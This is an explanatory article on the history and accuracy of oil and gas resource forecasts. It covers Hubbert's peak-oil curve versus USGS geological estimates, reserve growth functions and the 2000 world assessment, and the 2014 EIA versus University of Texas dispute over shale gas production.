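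The US Geological Survey was slow to change its assumption that unexplored rock held as much oil as explored rock. In *Petroleum Geology of the United States* (1963), Thomas Hendricks estimated that companies would find 1,000 billion barrels of oil in place and could economically produce 400 billion of them. In 1965 the Survey lowered the assumed ratio to one half, which Hubbert argued was still at least five times too high for rock on land. Vincent McKelvey, who later became the Survey's director, acknowledged that the figure of one half was largely a subjective judgement.

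### After the 1970 peak

US production peaked in 1970 at 3.5 billion barrels. Hubbert's higher case, with a total of 200 billion barrels, had the date right. But it put the peak at 3 billion barrels, 14% too low, as *World peak oil production still years away*, in the Oil and Gas Journal, points out. His main case was five years early. Even so, this was an impressive forecast to make 14 years ahead, when the industry had a large surplus of oil.

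The Survey's estimates remained high for a while. In 1972 the USGS put the country's total resource base of petroleum liquids at about 2,900 billion barrels. That figure covers far more than recoverable crude oil, and only 52 billion barrels of it were both identified and recoverable. By 1987, according to Sterman and colleagues, most estimates of the ultimate recoverable resource of the lower 48 states were between 200 and 250 billion barrels, less than half the highest figures of the 1960s.

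Politics helped settle the argument in Hubbert's favour. Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, describes how the Arab oil embargo of 1973 made shortage seem permanent and how President Carter's energy policy adopted Hubbert's view. The administration also pressed McKelvey, Hubbert's leading opponent, to resign as director, effective at the start of 1978. After Hubbert's death, a tribute from the National Academy of Sciences called his theory a "mathematical proof".

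Hubbert's forecast was not a proof, and the date of the peak also depended on trade policy. In the 1950s, importers could deliver foreign oil to the East Coast for 60% to 70% less than American oil cost. In 1959 the Eisenhower administration imposed mandatory limits on imports, and domestic production started to grow again. Cavallo argues in the second part of *Hubbert's model* that without those limits, American output would have peaked in 1957, with plenty of oil still in the ground. Neither an estimate of the oil in the ground nor a curve fitted to past production could have predicted the decision to limit imports.

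### Testing both methods on simulated data

Waiting to learn the true total would have taken decades, so Sterman and colleagues built a computer model in which they knew it. The model simulated the oil industry of the lower 48 states from 1870 to 2050. They then applied both methods to the simulated data, as though they were forecasting at various dates in that period.

The simulated country had 550 billion barrels underground. Companies explored the best areas first, invested in better technology and responded to prices. They could recover at most half of the oil, or 275 billion barrels, but competition from substitutes stopped them at 228 billion, the true total in the simulation. Simulated production peaked in 1968, two years before actual US production did.

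To imitate Hubbert, the researchers fitted a logistic curve to cumulative discoveries (all the oil produced so far plus the recoverable oil left in known fields). They started the data in 1900, tried many ceilings for the curve and kept the one that fitted best. Discovery data can show a coming decline earlier than production data, since discoveries in the real lower 48 peaked in the late 1930s, about three decades before output.

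To imitate the Survey, they added up the oil already produced, the recoverable oil in known fields, the extra oil that better technology would extract from those fields, and the oil still to be discovered. They calculated the last of these as

future discoveries = unexplored area × share within technical reach × expected oil per square mile × expected recovery rate.

The simulated geologists had perfect information about past production, known fields, the area already explored and current technology. They had to estimate only the future yield of drilling and the future recovery rate. They based both estimates on past experience, and new evidence took an average of 10 to 15 years to fully affect them.

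| Data up to | Logistic fit (billion barrels) | Error | Geological estimate (billion barrels) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | infinite | – | 71 | −69% |
| 1940 | 200 | −12% | 194 | −15% |
| 1950 | 155 | −32% | 417 | +83% |
| 1960 | 165 | −28% | 501 | +120% |
| 1970 | 170 | −25% | 384 | +68% |
| 1980 | 185 | −19% | 324 | +42% |
| 1990 | 207 | −9% | 315 | +38% |
| 2000 | 213 | −7% | 289 | +27% |

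The logistic fit gave an infinite ceiling in 1930 because the data did not yet show any effect of depletion. Better technology was making exploration more productive and cheaper oil was raising demand, which masked the decline in remaining oil. The estimate dropped to 350 billion barrels with data up to 1935 and then fell well below the true value, partly because the Great Depression slowed the growth of discoveries and this looked like depletion. The method also made no allowance for companies learning to recover more oil from known fields.

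With data up to 1955, the fit gave 165 billion barrels, well inside the range that Hubbert used in 1956. Its 99% confidence interval was 152 billion to 181 billion, so the true value of 228 billion was far above it. Such an interval allows for random scatter around the curve, but not for the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape.

The geological estimates peaked above 500 billion barrels around 1959 because the simulated geologists were slow to notice change. In 1960 they expected four times as much oil per foot as new drilling was finding. They also saw recovery rates improving and expected companies to eventually recover 55% of the oil, up from about 30% at the time, but the simulated rate had reached only 46% by 2020. These two errors compounded because the estimate of future discoveries is the yield multiplied by the recovery rate.

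Sterman and colleagues attributed Hubbert's accuracy to his mechanical method, which uses few inputs and leaves little room for biased judgement, rather than to luck. The simulation supports them on one point, because it explains why detailed geological work could produce a less accurate total than a simple curve. The supposedly bottom-up estimate assumed trends in yields and technology, and both assumptions were wrong in the same direction.

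But the researchers also built the Survey's slowness into the test as a 15-year delay. They justified the delay by noting that the Survey kept assuming a constant yield until 1965, although the sharpest fall had come in the 1940s. The simulation is therefore a fair imitation of the Survey but not of geological estimation in general, because a geologist who updated the yield every year would have overshot by less.

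The simulated history also favored Hubbert's curve because it contained a single long cycle of exploration and decline, with no new technique for extracting oil from a different kind of rock. Simulated production in 2020 was about 0.74 billion barrels and falling, but actual US production in 2019 was 4.5 billion.

### The reversal after 2008

Annual production fell to 1.8 billion barrels in 2008. Companies then combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock with high-pressure fluid. This let them produce large amounts of oil from shale and other rocks that had previously yielded too little. Output reached 4.0 billion barrels in 2018, above the 1970 peak, and 4.5 billion in 2019. Deming calculates that output in 2019 was more than 13 times what Hubbert's main case implied for that year and more than six times what his higher case implied.

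Hubbert's forecast for natural gas failed earlier than his forecast for oil. He put the country's ultimate gas resource at 1,000 trillion cubic feet and expected production to peak around 1976. It did peak in the early 1970s, but the government was holding the price of much of the gas far below that of oil. Wellhead prices then rose nearly sixfold between 1973 and 1983, which made new supplies worth producing. By 2005, according to Cavallo, gas production was about twice what Hubbert's model had forecast. Prices caused this structural break, while the later one in oil came mainly from technology.

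Deming concludes that the rise in oil production effectively falsified Hubbert's theory. Hubbert's defenders can reply that he was forecasting conventional oil, the kind that flows readily into an ordinary well, and that the new production was of a different kind. Hubbert did define his 150 billion barrels as crude oil that companies could produce with methods then in use. He counted American oil shale separately and estimated that it could yield 1,000 billion barrels.

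That category excludes most of the new oil, despite the similar name. The Colorado oil shales that Hubbert had in mind contain a solid that producers must heat to make oil. Fractured shale wells produce liquid crude oil, which official statistics count with all other crude. Zapp's 1962 bulletin lists hydraulic fracturing as a technique that was already increasing production, though it affected only a small share of wells.

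Hubbert's 1956 total covers the lower 48 states and the waters next to them, while Deming's figures cover the whole country, including Alaska. But Hubbert's forecast was too low even without Alaska. Alaska produced less than 0.2 billion barrels a year in 2018 and 2019, so the other states passed the old peak without it. By the end of 2021, the whole country had produced 239 billion barrels. Survey geologists once estimated that Alaska would eventually yield about 30 billion. Even if Alaska had already produced all of that, the other states would have produced 209 billion, more than the all-time total in Hubbert's higher case.

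Hubbert's total of 200 billion barrels would have been too low even without shale. Cavallo reports that the lower 48 had produced about 170 billion barrels by 2002 and were adding 1.76 billion a year. At that rate they would have passed 200 billion around 2019 without the shale boom, or somewhat later if output had kept falling. Production also declined more slowly than it would have on a symmetrical curve. The logistic curve in the earlier example peaks at 3 billion barrels a year and falls to 1.0 billion 38 years later. Actual output in 2008, 38 years after the peak, was 1.8 billion, though this included Alaska. Hubbert had expected better recovery methods to slow the decline, but not to reverse it.

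The most reasonable reading is that Hubbert forecast American crude oil production on the assumption that no new method would open up a large new source, and that this assumption held for about five decades. A defender could also exclude deep-water oil and improved recovery, since neither was possible with the methods of 1956, but a forecast that covers only oil from old methods would be of little use to anyone planning the country's oil supply and almost impossible to test.

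Deming goes too far when he argues that the forecast had no predictive validity even in 1956 because Hubbert had admitted that production could have several peaks. Forecasters often choose one likely path among several possible ones, and Hubbert's choice was a better guide to the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s than the Survey's optimism. But Deming is right that Hubbert had evidence against a single peak. In Illinois, a new technique had produced a second, higher peak within his lifetime.

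Deming also argues that Hubbert's optimistic critics deserve more credit. In 1957 the oil economist Richard Gonzalez defended an estimate of 300 billion barrels for ultimate total US production, and McKelvey wrote in 1959 that human ingenuity would keep enlarging usable resources. Both now look right about the direction. The country had produced 239 billion barrels by 2021 and, at around 4 billion a year, would pass 300 billion in the late 2030s. But neither argument included a date for the next surge, and anyone who relied on them in 1960 would not have foreseen the 38-year decline. The Survey's estimate of 590 billion barrels is still more than twice what the country has produced.

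### Predictions of a world peak

Forecasts of a peak in world production have done worse. In 1956 Hubbert assumed that the world would eventually produce 1,250 billion barrels and that output would peak around 2000 at about two and a half times its 1956 level. His world total was much less certain than his American one. It included 375 billion barrels for the Middle East, which he described as a rough figure after new discoveries had shown Weeks's estimate of 155 billion to be far too low.

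Later forecasters had more data but did no better. In 1977 President Carter said that world production could probably keep rising for only another six or eight years. In 1998 Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère predicted a peak soon after 2000, followed by an irreversible decline. Deming reports that world output instead rose from 21.7 billion barrels in 1977 to 34 billion in 2018. Cavallo's 2005 forecast of a peak by 2025 covered only conventional oil, so these totals cannot show whether it was right.

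Hubbert's logistic method looked more promising in an earlier simulation of the whole world. Sterman and Richardson (1983), in *An Experiment To Evaluate Methods For Estimating Fossil Fuel Resources*, found that it could accurately estimate the total resource as early as 20 years before the global peak. This is difficult to use in practice, because forecasters don't know in advance whether the peak is less than 20 years away.

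Slow growth in world demand also made the peak date predicted by Hubbert's method more sensitive to errors in the estimated amount of oil. American demand had grown by 4.7% a year in the 1950s, so even a large amount of extra oil would not have delayed the peak for long. World consumption grew by only about 1.2% a year between 1990 and 2002, a rate that doubles consumption in 58 years. If a forecaster underestimates the world's oil by 1,000 billion barrels, the missed oil would last 29 years at the 2018 rate of production. Cavallo added that the remaining exporters might choose to limit output and raise prices long before geology required it, in which case the date of the peak would depend more on their decisions than on the amount of oil left.

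## Why do estimates of an oil field's size grow after discovery?

Early estimates of an oil field are usually too low because companies count only the oil they have good evidence for and can extract profitably with current methods. They raise the estimate as they drill more wells and improve those methods. This reserve growth is one reason fixed totals like Hubbert's became outdated. Forecasters can allow for it by using how much estimates for older fields have grown, as the US Geological Survey did in 2000 for the world outside the United States.

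### Estimating a field from its rock

Engineers usually make the first estimate from the bottom up, by multiplying a few measured or assumed quantities:

recoverable oil = V × φ × S × R / B.

V is the volume of oil-bearing rock. Porosity, φ, is the share of that volume made up of pores, and saturation, S, is the share of the pore space filled with oil instead of water. B accounts for the oil shrinking as gas escapes from it on the way to the surface. The recovery factor, R, is the share of the oil the company can extract.

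Suppose the oil-bearing rock is 20 metres thick and covers 20 square kilometres, or 400 million cubic metres in all. With a porosity of 20% and an oil saturation of 75%, it holds 60 million cubic metres of oil, which shrinks to 50 million at the surface if the formation volume factor, B, is 1.2. That is about 314 million barrels. If the company can recover 32% of it, the field's estimated size is about 100 million barrels.

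Mistakes in these factors can make an estimate too high or too low, and the estimates for some fields do shrink. *The Nature and Importance of Reserve Growth* (Thompson, Sorrell and Speirs, 2009) describes a study of 934 fields in the Gulf of Mexico. Between 1975 and 2002, the estimates for about half of the fields grew, a fifth shrank and the rest hardly changed. The fields whose estimates grew were on average six times larger than those whose estimates shrank.

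### Why the first figure is usually low

Estimates grow partly because reporting rules require American companies to be reasonably certain of recovering the *proved* reserves they report. Attanasi, Mast and Root, in *Oil, gas field growth projections*, explain that the standard is strict because these figures appear in financial statements and contracts. Under one common definition, a field has a 90% chance of yielding more than its proved figure. The total of many such figures is even more cautious, because it is unlikely that most fields will fall short of their proved figures at the same time.

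Databases for other countries mostly use *proved plus probable* reserves, which should be too high as often as too low. These estimates still rise on average, so caution cannot be the only cause of growth. Thompson and colleagues studied official British figures, which they took to be proved plus probable estimates. Estimates for fields of more than 500 million barrels rose by about 50% over 27 years, and none fell. Estimates for smaller fields rose by only 20%, and fell for many of those found after 1980.

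Incomplete drilling is another cause. Later wells may show that the oil extends further than the first ones suggested, or reach separate reservoirs above or below. In the Gulf of Mexico study, new reservoirs were the main source of growth. If the field in the example turned out to cover 30 square kilometres instead of 20, its estimate would rise to 150 million barrels.

Companies also learn to recover more of the oil, for example by injecting water, steam or carbon dioxide. If they raised recovery in the enlarged field from 32% to 45%, the estimate would reach about 212 million barrels. The International Energy Agency put average recovery worldwide at about 34% in 2008, and each extra percentage point would add roughly 80 billion barrels.

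Higher oil prices can raise an estimate immediately, because reserves include only oil that is profitable to produce. They also encourage more drilling.

The Midway-Sunset field in California, discovered in 1894, shows how long growth can continue. Gautier, Klett and Pierce report in *Global Significance of Reserve Growth* that its recoverable oil was estimated at roughly 1 billion barrels in about 1965. Figures compiled by 2004 put the oil originally in place at 7.5 billion barrels and recovery at 46%, or about 3.5 billion recoverable barrels.

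By 1965 companies had been producing from the field for decades and had drilled more than 20,000 wells in the surrounding basin, so lack of experience was probably not the main problem. But injecting steam, which thins heavy oil so that it flows more easily, was still new. If the later figure for oil in place is right, the 1965 estimate assumed that only about 13% was recoverable. It was in effect a projection of what the field would yield if production methods stayed the same, which they did not.

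### Correcting estimates with a growth function

A *growth function* gives the average factor by which size estimates for past fields rose as the fields aged. It resembles the RAND correction for chemical plants, except that it varies with the field's age. Forecasters who apply it to individual fields combine the bottom-up and top-down methods, because they start with a bottom-up estimate for each field and extrapolate the trend in how such estimates change.

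Klett (2003), in *Graphical Comparison of Reserve-Growth Models for Conventional Oil and Gas Accumulations*, explains how the Geological Survey builds one. Analysts group fields by year of discovery and add up their estimated sizes, counting past production. They divide each group's total by its total a year earlier, and then fit a typical annual factor for each age. If m₀ is the factor for a field's first year, m₁ for its second and so on, the growth after n years is

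G(n) = m₀ × m₁ × … × mₙ₋₁.

The estimate grows like compound interest, at a rate that falls as the field gets older. In the function the Survey used in 2000, the first three annual factors are about 1.91, 1.30 and 1.15, so an initial estimate of 100 million barrels grows to 284 million in three years. The table compares that function with one based on NRG, a commercial database that covers only American fields of at least a million barrels.

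| Years since discovery | Survey function, 2000 (million barrels) | NRG function for oil fields (million barrels) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 191 | 263 |
| 5 | 328 | 479 |
| 10 | 415 | 564 |
| 20 | 514 | 694 |
| 30 | 602 | 773 |

Both functions describe fields in the lower 48 states, but they differ by 28% after 30 years. The field's age matters even more. If a field is already ten years old when it is estimated to hold 100 million barrels, the Survey's function multiplies that estimate by G(40)/G(10), or 1.63, over the next 30 years instead of by 6.02.

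Forecasting with growth functions assumes that technology and prices will keep affecting estimates as they did in the past. Attanasi and colleagues tested this assumption with functions fitted to American data from 1977 to 1991. Over the next five years, size estimates for known oil fields grew by 33% less than the functions predicted, and those for gas fields grew by 25% more. Oil prices had fallen well below their 1991 level while gas prices had mostly risen, which probably explains part of both errors.

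### The world forecast of 2000

The Survey's World Petroleum Assessment 2000 estimated potential additions to oil and gas reserves outside the United States between 1996 and 2025. To forecast the growth of known fields, Schmoker and Klett would have preferred a growth function based on fields around the world, as they explain in *Estimating Potential Reserve Growth of Known (Discovered) Fields*, but the records were too unreliable. They used the function for American fields because they thought ignoring growth would be a bigger mistake.

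Applying the function to 13,618 fields raised their estimated oil by 612 billion barrels, from 1,398 billion to 2,010 billion. The increase was only 44% because about 90% of the oil was in fields more than 15 years old. Schmoker and Klett gave a 90% range of 192 billion to 1,031 billion barrels for the increase. They assumed that growth could be anywhere from zero to twice the central estimate, with values near the middle most likely, rather than basing the range on past errors.

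Geologists estimated undiscovered oil separately from the bottom up. They divided the promising regions into 246 units, judged how many fields remained to be found in each and how large they might be, and arrived at a total of 649 billion barrels.

*An Evaluation of the USGS World Petroleum Assessment 2000* (Klett, Gautier and Ahlbrandt, 2007) compared both forecasts with what companies had added by the end of 2003, 27% of the way through the forecast period. Gas is counted as the amount of oil with the same energy.

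| Source of additions | Forecast for 1996–2025 (billion barrels) | Added in 1996–2003 (billion barrels) | Share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of known fields, oil | 612 | 171 | 28% |
| New fields, oil | 649 | 69 | 11% |
| Growth of known fields, gas | 551 | 283 | 51% |
| New fields, gas | 778 | 76 | 10% |

The forecast for the growth of known oil fields looks almost exactly right, but additions were slightly behind schedule. The Survey's function assumes that growth slows as fields age, so a 20-year-old field gets about 31% of its 30-year growth in the first eight of those years. The same function badly underestimated early growth in gas, which makes the close match for oil weaker evidence that American growth rates apply elsewhere.

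### Why companies found so little new oil

The geologists estimated that companies could find 649 billion barrels, so the low figure for discoveries does not prove them wrong. Klett and colleagues suggested that companies preferred to invest in known fields, which was cheaper and less risky than exploration. Politics and economics also held back investment in many countries.

Regional figures partly support this explanation. Ahlbrandt's *U.S. Geological Survey World Petroleum Assessment 2000 Compiled PowerPoint Slides* puts undiscovered oil in the Middle East and North Africa at 230 billion barrels, but companies had found only 13.5 billion there by 2003, or 6%. In sub-Saharan Africa, where they were exploring deep water off the west coast, they found 20 billion of an expected 72 billion, or 28%. But excluding the Middle East and North Africa raises the overall share found only to 13%, so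 restricted access there cannot explain most of the shortfall.

Estimates for the new fields should also grow. The geologists had forecast how large undiscovered fields would be when fully developed, while the 69 billion barrels were early estimates. If those estimates doubled over the next 30 years, as the Survey's function predicts for four-year-old American fields, the share found would be about 21%. Estimates for fields abroad may grow less because they usually start out less cautious.

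On the other hand, companies tend to find the largest fields first, so discoveries should have run ahead of an even pace, but they fell behind it. Low exploration probably explains a substantial part of the gap, but these totals cannot show how much. A better test would compare the oil found per exploratory well with the amount the geologists expected.

### The hindcast on 186 giant fields

The Survey also tested its American growth function on older data from abroad. Klett and Schmoker (2005), in *Reserve growth of the world's giant oil fields*, studied 186 fields outside the United States and Canada, each discovered before 1981 and containing more than 500 million barrels. The fields' combined estimated size rose 26% between 1981 and 1996, from 617 billion to 777 billion barrels.

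Klett (2005), in *United States geological survey's reserve-growth models and their implementation*, reported that a forecast based on American fields closely matched this increase. The forecast also matched growth separately for fields inside and outside OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries. Thompson and colleagues, however, say that the fields grew by more than American functions predicted. The two accounts may refer to different functions, since Ahlbrandt's slides compare actual growth with three functions.

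No one could have made this forecast in 1981. The government began collecting the American field data only in 1977, so the function relied on growth that happened after 1981. That growth was in different fields from the ones being forecast, so the test was still partly independent.

The match also hides large changes in the estimates for individual fields. In Ahlbrandt's preliminary figures, the estimate for one giant field rose by 32.9 billion barrels and another's fell by 18.4 billion. Schmoker and Klett therefore published their growth forecast only for the world as a whole.

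### Objections and later checks

Critics argued that American growth rates should not apply abroad, because much of the growth in the United States came from its strict reporting rules. Regional records support them. At the rates Verma (2007) gives in *The Reality of Reserve Growth*, a field first reported at 100 million barrels would grow over 25 years to 460 million if it were onshore in the United States, 200 million in West Siberia and about 130 million in the British North Sea. Part of the difference arises because Verma counted the years from discovery in the United States but from first production in the other two regions. He also points to low investment in Siberia, and to the high cost of developing British fields, which led companies to estimate them more carefully at the start.

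Governments may also revise reserves for political reasons. Estimates for the 186 giant fields grew by 160 billion barrels, 120 billion of them between 1986 and 1991. Several OPEC members raised their official reserves sharply in the late 1980s, and critics suspect that they wanted larger production quotas. A growth function based only on a field's age could not have predicted such a jump, even if it got the 15-year total right. Politics cannot explain all of the growth, however, because estimates for the giant fields outside OPEC grew by 63%, compared with 22% inside it.

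The same doubt applies to the evaluation of the 2000 forecast, because almost half of the 171 billion barrels of growth was in the Middle East and North Africa, where the figures are hardest to check. Changes to the databases can also look like growth. Thompson and colleagues cite a study by Stark and Chew that found 465 billion barrels of apparent growth worldwide between 1995 and 2003. Stark and Chew classed only 175 billion of this as ordinary reserve growth and attributed the rest to new and revised data, which could include fields missing from earlier editions of the databases. The 175 billion is close to the Survey's 171 billion, so the Survey's count may have avoided most of this problem.

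Thompson and colleagues later compared the 2000 and 2007 editions of the industry database that the Survey had used. Estimates for older fields outside the United States had risen by 13.9%. At an even pace, the Survey's forecast of 44% over 30 years would imply about 10% in seven years, so growth was faster than forecast. But Saudi Arabia and Iran accounted for more than half of the worldwide growth. Thompson and colleagues concluded that it was premature to call the forecast discredited, but that its errors might have cancelled out.

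The forecast period ended in 2025, but no evaluation of the full 30 years seems to have been published. In 2011 the Survey switched to a new method for assessing reserve growth, published that year by Klett, Attanasi and colleagues.

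## Did finer geological detail improve forecasts of US shale gas?

Finer geological detail improved the forecasts for some shale formations but not the forecast for total output. In 2014 researchers at the University of Texas at Austin forecast that gas production from four large formations, the Marcellus, Haynesville, Barnett and Fayetteville, would peak in 2020 and then fall steeply. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) used coarser data and expected growth followed by a long plateau. The Barnett and Fayetteville declined, as the Texas team expected. But the Marcellus and Haynesville grew so much that the four together apparently produced more in 2024 than either group had forecast.

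### Counties and square miles

The EIA and the Texas team both made bottom-up estimates, so comparing their forecasts tests how small the components should be, not whether a bottom-up estimate beats a trend model. According to Scientific American's *The Battle Over The Battle of the Forecasts*, the EIA divided shale regions by county and used the productivity of existing wells in each county to forecast that of future wells. The Texas team did the same for blocks of one square mile. It expected the four formations to produce about half as much gas in 2030 as the EIA forecast.

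The size of the blocks matters because shale gas is unevenly spread. Companies drill the best spots they can find in a county first, so later wells yield less. Suppose a county has 100 blocks with room for one well each. Wells in 20 good blocks would each produce 6 billion cubic feet of gas over their lifetimes, and wells in the other 80 would each produce 1 billion. Companies have drilled 15 of the good blocks and 5 of the poor ones, for an average of 4.75 billion per well. A forecaster who applies that average to the 80 remaining blocks expects 380 billion cubic feet. But only 5 of those blocks are good and 75 are poor, so they will produce 5 × 6 + 75 × 1, or 105 billion. Zapp made the same mistake when he assumed a constant yield.

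The Texas model also included economics. David Hughes, an earth scientist and critic of the EIA, describes it in Resilience's *Fracking Fracas* (2014). The researchers sorted the blocks into tiers by productivity and estimated what gas from each tier would cost to produce. They calculated how many more wells each tier could hold, given that wells drilled too close together draw on the same gas. Then they assumed a future gas price, which determined how much drilling would be profitable.

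The projected 2020 peak therefore depended on the team's price assumptions, which came from the reference case, or main scenario, of the EIA's own *Annual Energy Outlook* for 2014. Higher prices would have made more blocks worth drilling and raised the forecast.

The EIA had not published its forecasts for individual shale gas formations. Mason Inman, who reported on the dispute for *Nature*, writes in WellWiki's *EIA's projections for individual shale gas plays* that an analyst at the agency supplied the spreadsheets on request. Descriptions of the EIA's combined forecast for the four formations differ a little. *Scientific American* says output levels off by 2020, while Hughes says it peaks in 2025, at 43% above the 2014 level, and then stays on an uneven plateau. By Hughes's figures, the EIA's forecast was 93% above the Texas forecast for 2030 and 282% above it for 2040.

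### The objections to Nature's report

Inman's December 2014 article, "Natural gas: the fracking fallacy", presented the two forecasts as rivals and warned that the country might be relying on gas that would not be produced. Both the EIA and the leaders of the Texas project wrote to *Nature* to object.

Howard Gruenspecht, the EIA's deputy administrator, accused the journal of "inaccurate and distorted reporting". In a letter, he disputed the focus on block size. According to a summary by the Marcellus Shale Coalition, an industry group, he pointed out that the two studies also differed in well spacing, drilling costs, prices and the assumed rate of technological improvement.

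The letter also criticised *Nature*'s reliance on Tad Patzek, a petroleum engineer at the University of Texas who had warned of "a major fiasco". UPI (2014) reports that the EIA considered Patzek's part in the research limited and called Patzek a leading figure in the peak oil movement. Patzek was an author of one of the five papers the article cited. The EIA's criticism is a reason to be careful with Patzek's interpretation, but not with the production forecasts.

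Scott Tinker and Svetlana Ikonnikova, who led the Texas project, complained of bias and said the two groups worked together. They called the EIA's result "one possible outcome of our model", in a passage quoted in Inside Energy's *Nature's “Battle Of The Forecasts” No Real Battle, Say EIA and UT* (2014). Tinker had also called the team's estimates conservative and said production could turn out higher.

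Hughes replied, correctly, that the two sets of numbers were plainly different. The model can produce both results under different assumptions, which makes it useful for exploring those assumptions. But its published central case still implied a peak in 2020, and readers could reasonably treat that as the team's forecast at those prices.

### What the four formations produced

The EIA surveys gas producers every year. The table's 2014 and 2015 figures come from the EIA's *U.S. shale plays*, the 2016 and 2017 figures from a later edition, and the 2020 and 2021 figures from *Proved Reserves of Crude Oil and Natural Gas in the United States* (2022). The 2022 figures come from *Natural gas, wet after lease separation, production and proved reserves*, and the 2023 and 2024 figures from its next edition. All figures are in trillion cubic feet a year, and the Haynesville column includes the Bossier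 shale.

| Year | Marcellus | Haynesville | Barnett | Fayetteville | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 4.9 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 9.1 |
| 2015 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 9.7 |
| 2016 | 6.3 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 9.9 |
| 2017 | 6.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 10.5 |
| 2020 | 9.3 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 14.3 |
| 2021 | 9.9 | 4.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 15.5 |
| 2022 | 10.3 | 5.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 16.2 |
| 2023 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 16.8 |
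| 2024 | 10.6 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 16.2 |

These are survey estimates, and the EIA warns in *U.S. Crude Oil and Natural Gas Proved Reserves, Year-end 2019* (2021) that they are not its official production statistics. The Barnett's sudden drop between 2021 and 2022 is probably due to a change in the data, not a collapse in output. In a separate series, *Crude Oil and Natural Gas Production from Shale and Tight Formations*, the EIA reports Barnett production of 1.6 billion cubic feet a day in 2024, or about 0.6 trillion for the year, which is still only a third of the 2014 figure.

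Combined output from the four formations kept rising until 2023 instead of peaking in 2020. In 2024 it was 78% above the 2014 level, whereas the EIA had forecast a 43% rise for 2025. The survey may exaggerate the gap because it counts gas before processing plants remove the liquids. The separate series counts only the dry gas that remains, and its 2024 total for the four formations, about 14.7 trillion cubic feet, is still 61% above the survey's 2014 figure.

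The Texas team's forecast for 2030 could still come true, but only if production falls by more than half between 2024 and 2030. That forecast was roughly a quarter below the 2014 level, if the EIA's projected plateau in 2030 was about as high as its peak.

The formations had very different records, however, and neither forecast was closer for all four.

| Formation | Texas forecast | EIA forecast | Change in output, 2014–2024 | Closer so far |
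|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcellus | 26% less gas than the EIA expected in 2030 | More gas than Texas through 2040 | +116% | EIA |
| Haynesville | A rise around 2020, then a deep decline | A new peak in 2027, over 50% above that of 2012 | +250% | EIA |
| Barnett | Decline after 2014 | Recovery to the 2011 peak by 2040 | −78% | Texas |
| Fayetteville | Rapid decline after 2012 | A rise to nearly double the 2012 peak by 2036 | −70% | Texas |

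The Texas forecast did best on the Fayetteville, where the EIA expected growth to start in 2014 but output fell by more than two-thirds. On the Barnett, the Texas team predicted the direction correctly but was probably still too optimistic. Hughes noted at the time that its forecast seemed to require much more drilling than companies were doing, and that Barnett production had already peaked in 2011.

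The EIA's critics were wrong about the Haynesville. Hughes called the EIA's forecasts of a new peak there and a rise in the Fayetteville "bizarre". He was right about the Fayetteville, but Haynesville output more than tripled.

Haynesville output dipped in 2024, mainly because companies had cut back drilling. Xu reports in *EIA* (Oil and Gas Journal) that the area had 53% fewer drilling rigs in September 2024 than in January 2023. Gas prices then rose by 60% in 2025, and production in the surrounding region grew by 4%. It grew by another 7% in the first half of 2026, according to the EIA's *United States on track for record natural gas production in 2026* (2026). Growth around the Marcellus has also slowed, but the EIA attributes this to a shortage of pipelines. Neither slowdown is good evidence that the best drilling spots have run out.

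The EIA's total was closer partly because it overestimated output from the Barnett and Fayetteville and underestimated output from the Marcellus and Haynesville, so its errors offset one another. Between 2014 and 2024, annual output fell by 2.1 trillion cubic feet in the Barnett and Fayetteville and rose by 9.2 trillion in the Marcellus and Haynesville. Forecasting the two shrinking formations correctly therefore helped little in planning for the total, but it mattered a great deal for building pipelines in Arkansas, where the Fayetteville lies.

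### The national record

Total US gas production is a poor way to settle this dispute. It reached a record 118.5 billion cubic feet a day in 2025, according to the EIA's *U.S. natural gas production reached a new record in 2025* (2026). About half of that year's growth came from the Permian region of Texas and New Mexico, which the Texas forecast did not cover and where most of the additional gas is produced along with oil.

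Some news outlets ignored this limit in 2014. Scientific American cites an Ars Technica headline that US gas production could peak in 2020. But the EIA expected output from the four formations to level off while national output kept growing, and it was right. In the survey, the four formations' share of all US shale gas fell from 68% in 2014 to 49% in 2024, while annual shale gas output from the Permian rose from 1.7 trillion cubic feet in 2016 to 8.2 trillion in 2024.

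### Why production beat the forecasts

The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (March 2026) compares projections from editions of the Outlook back to 2005 with what happened. Each edition contains several scenarios, and since the late 2000s gas production has grown faster than projected in nearly all of them. In some years it exceeded even the High Oil and Gas Supply case, which assumes that companies develop resources faster.

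The EIA mainly credits better wells, with longer horizontal sections, improved fracturing and higher gas recovery, which lowered costs. Demand also grew as power companies closed coal plants and exporters shipped more liquefied gas. The agency's oil projections were also too low, because the same techniques reversed the decline that had followed the 1970 peak. The high and low supply cases for oil generally bracketed the outcome, but even the optimistic projections showed output growing too slowly.

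A detailed map of past wells cannot show how good future wells will be. In the imaginary county, if longer wells doubled the yield of every block, the remaining 80 blocks would produce 210 billion cubic feet. The block-by-block forecast of 105 billion would be half the true figure, and a finer map would not reduce the error because every block shares it. The forecast based on the county average, 380 billion, would still be too high. Forecasters therefore need both a map of the best spots and an estimate of technical progress, and the map is easier to improve.

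The Texas data were also old by the time of the dispute. According to Hughes, they ended in 2010 for the Barnett and around 2011 for the other formations, while the EIA's data ran to 2012. Both groups seriously underestimated the first few years of Marcellus growth.

The Texas forecast was too low, most likely because the team misjudged how much gas each well would produce and at what cost. Gas prices do not explain the error. The team used the EIA's projected prices, and the EIA found that actual prices had generally been lower. With the actual prices, the team's model would probably have forecast even less drilling and less gas.

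Better wells can also explain why production fell in some formations while the total grew. Cheap gas from the most productive formations lowered the price, which made drilling less profitable in places like the Barnett. A forecaster who studies each formation separately can miss this competition, even with detailed geological data.

Block size may not have been the main reason the Texas forecast was so low. *Drilling Deeper*, a report by Hughes for the Post Carbon Institute, made a third forecast from the records of all the wells in each formation. It rated well quality by county and part of a county, areas much larger than the Texas blocks, and assumed that companies would drill the best areas first. It put the peak even earlier, in 2016. Hughes and the EIA both worked with counties but reached opposite conclusions, so assumptions about drilling rates and well yields must have mattered a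 great deal.

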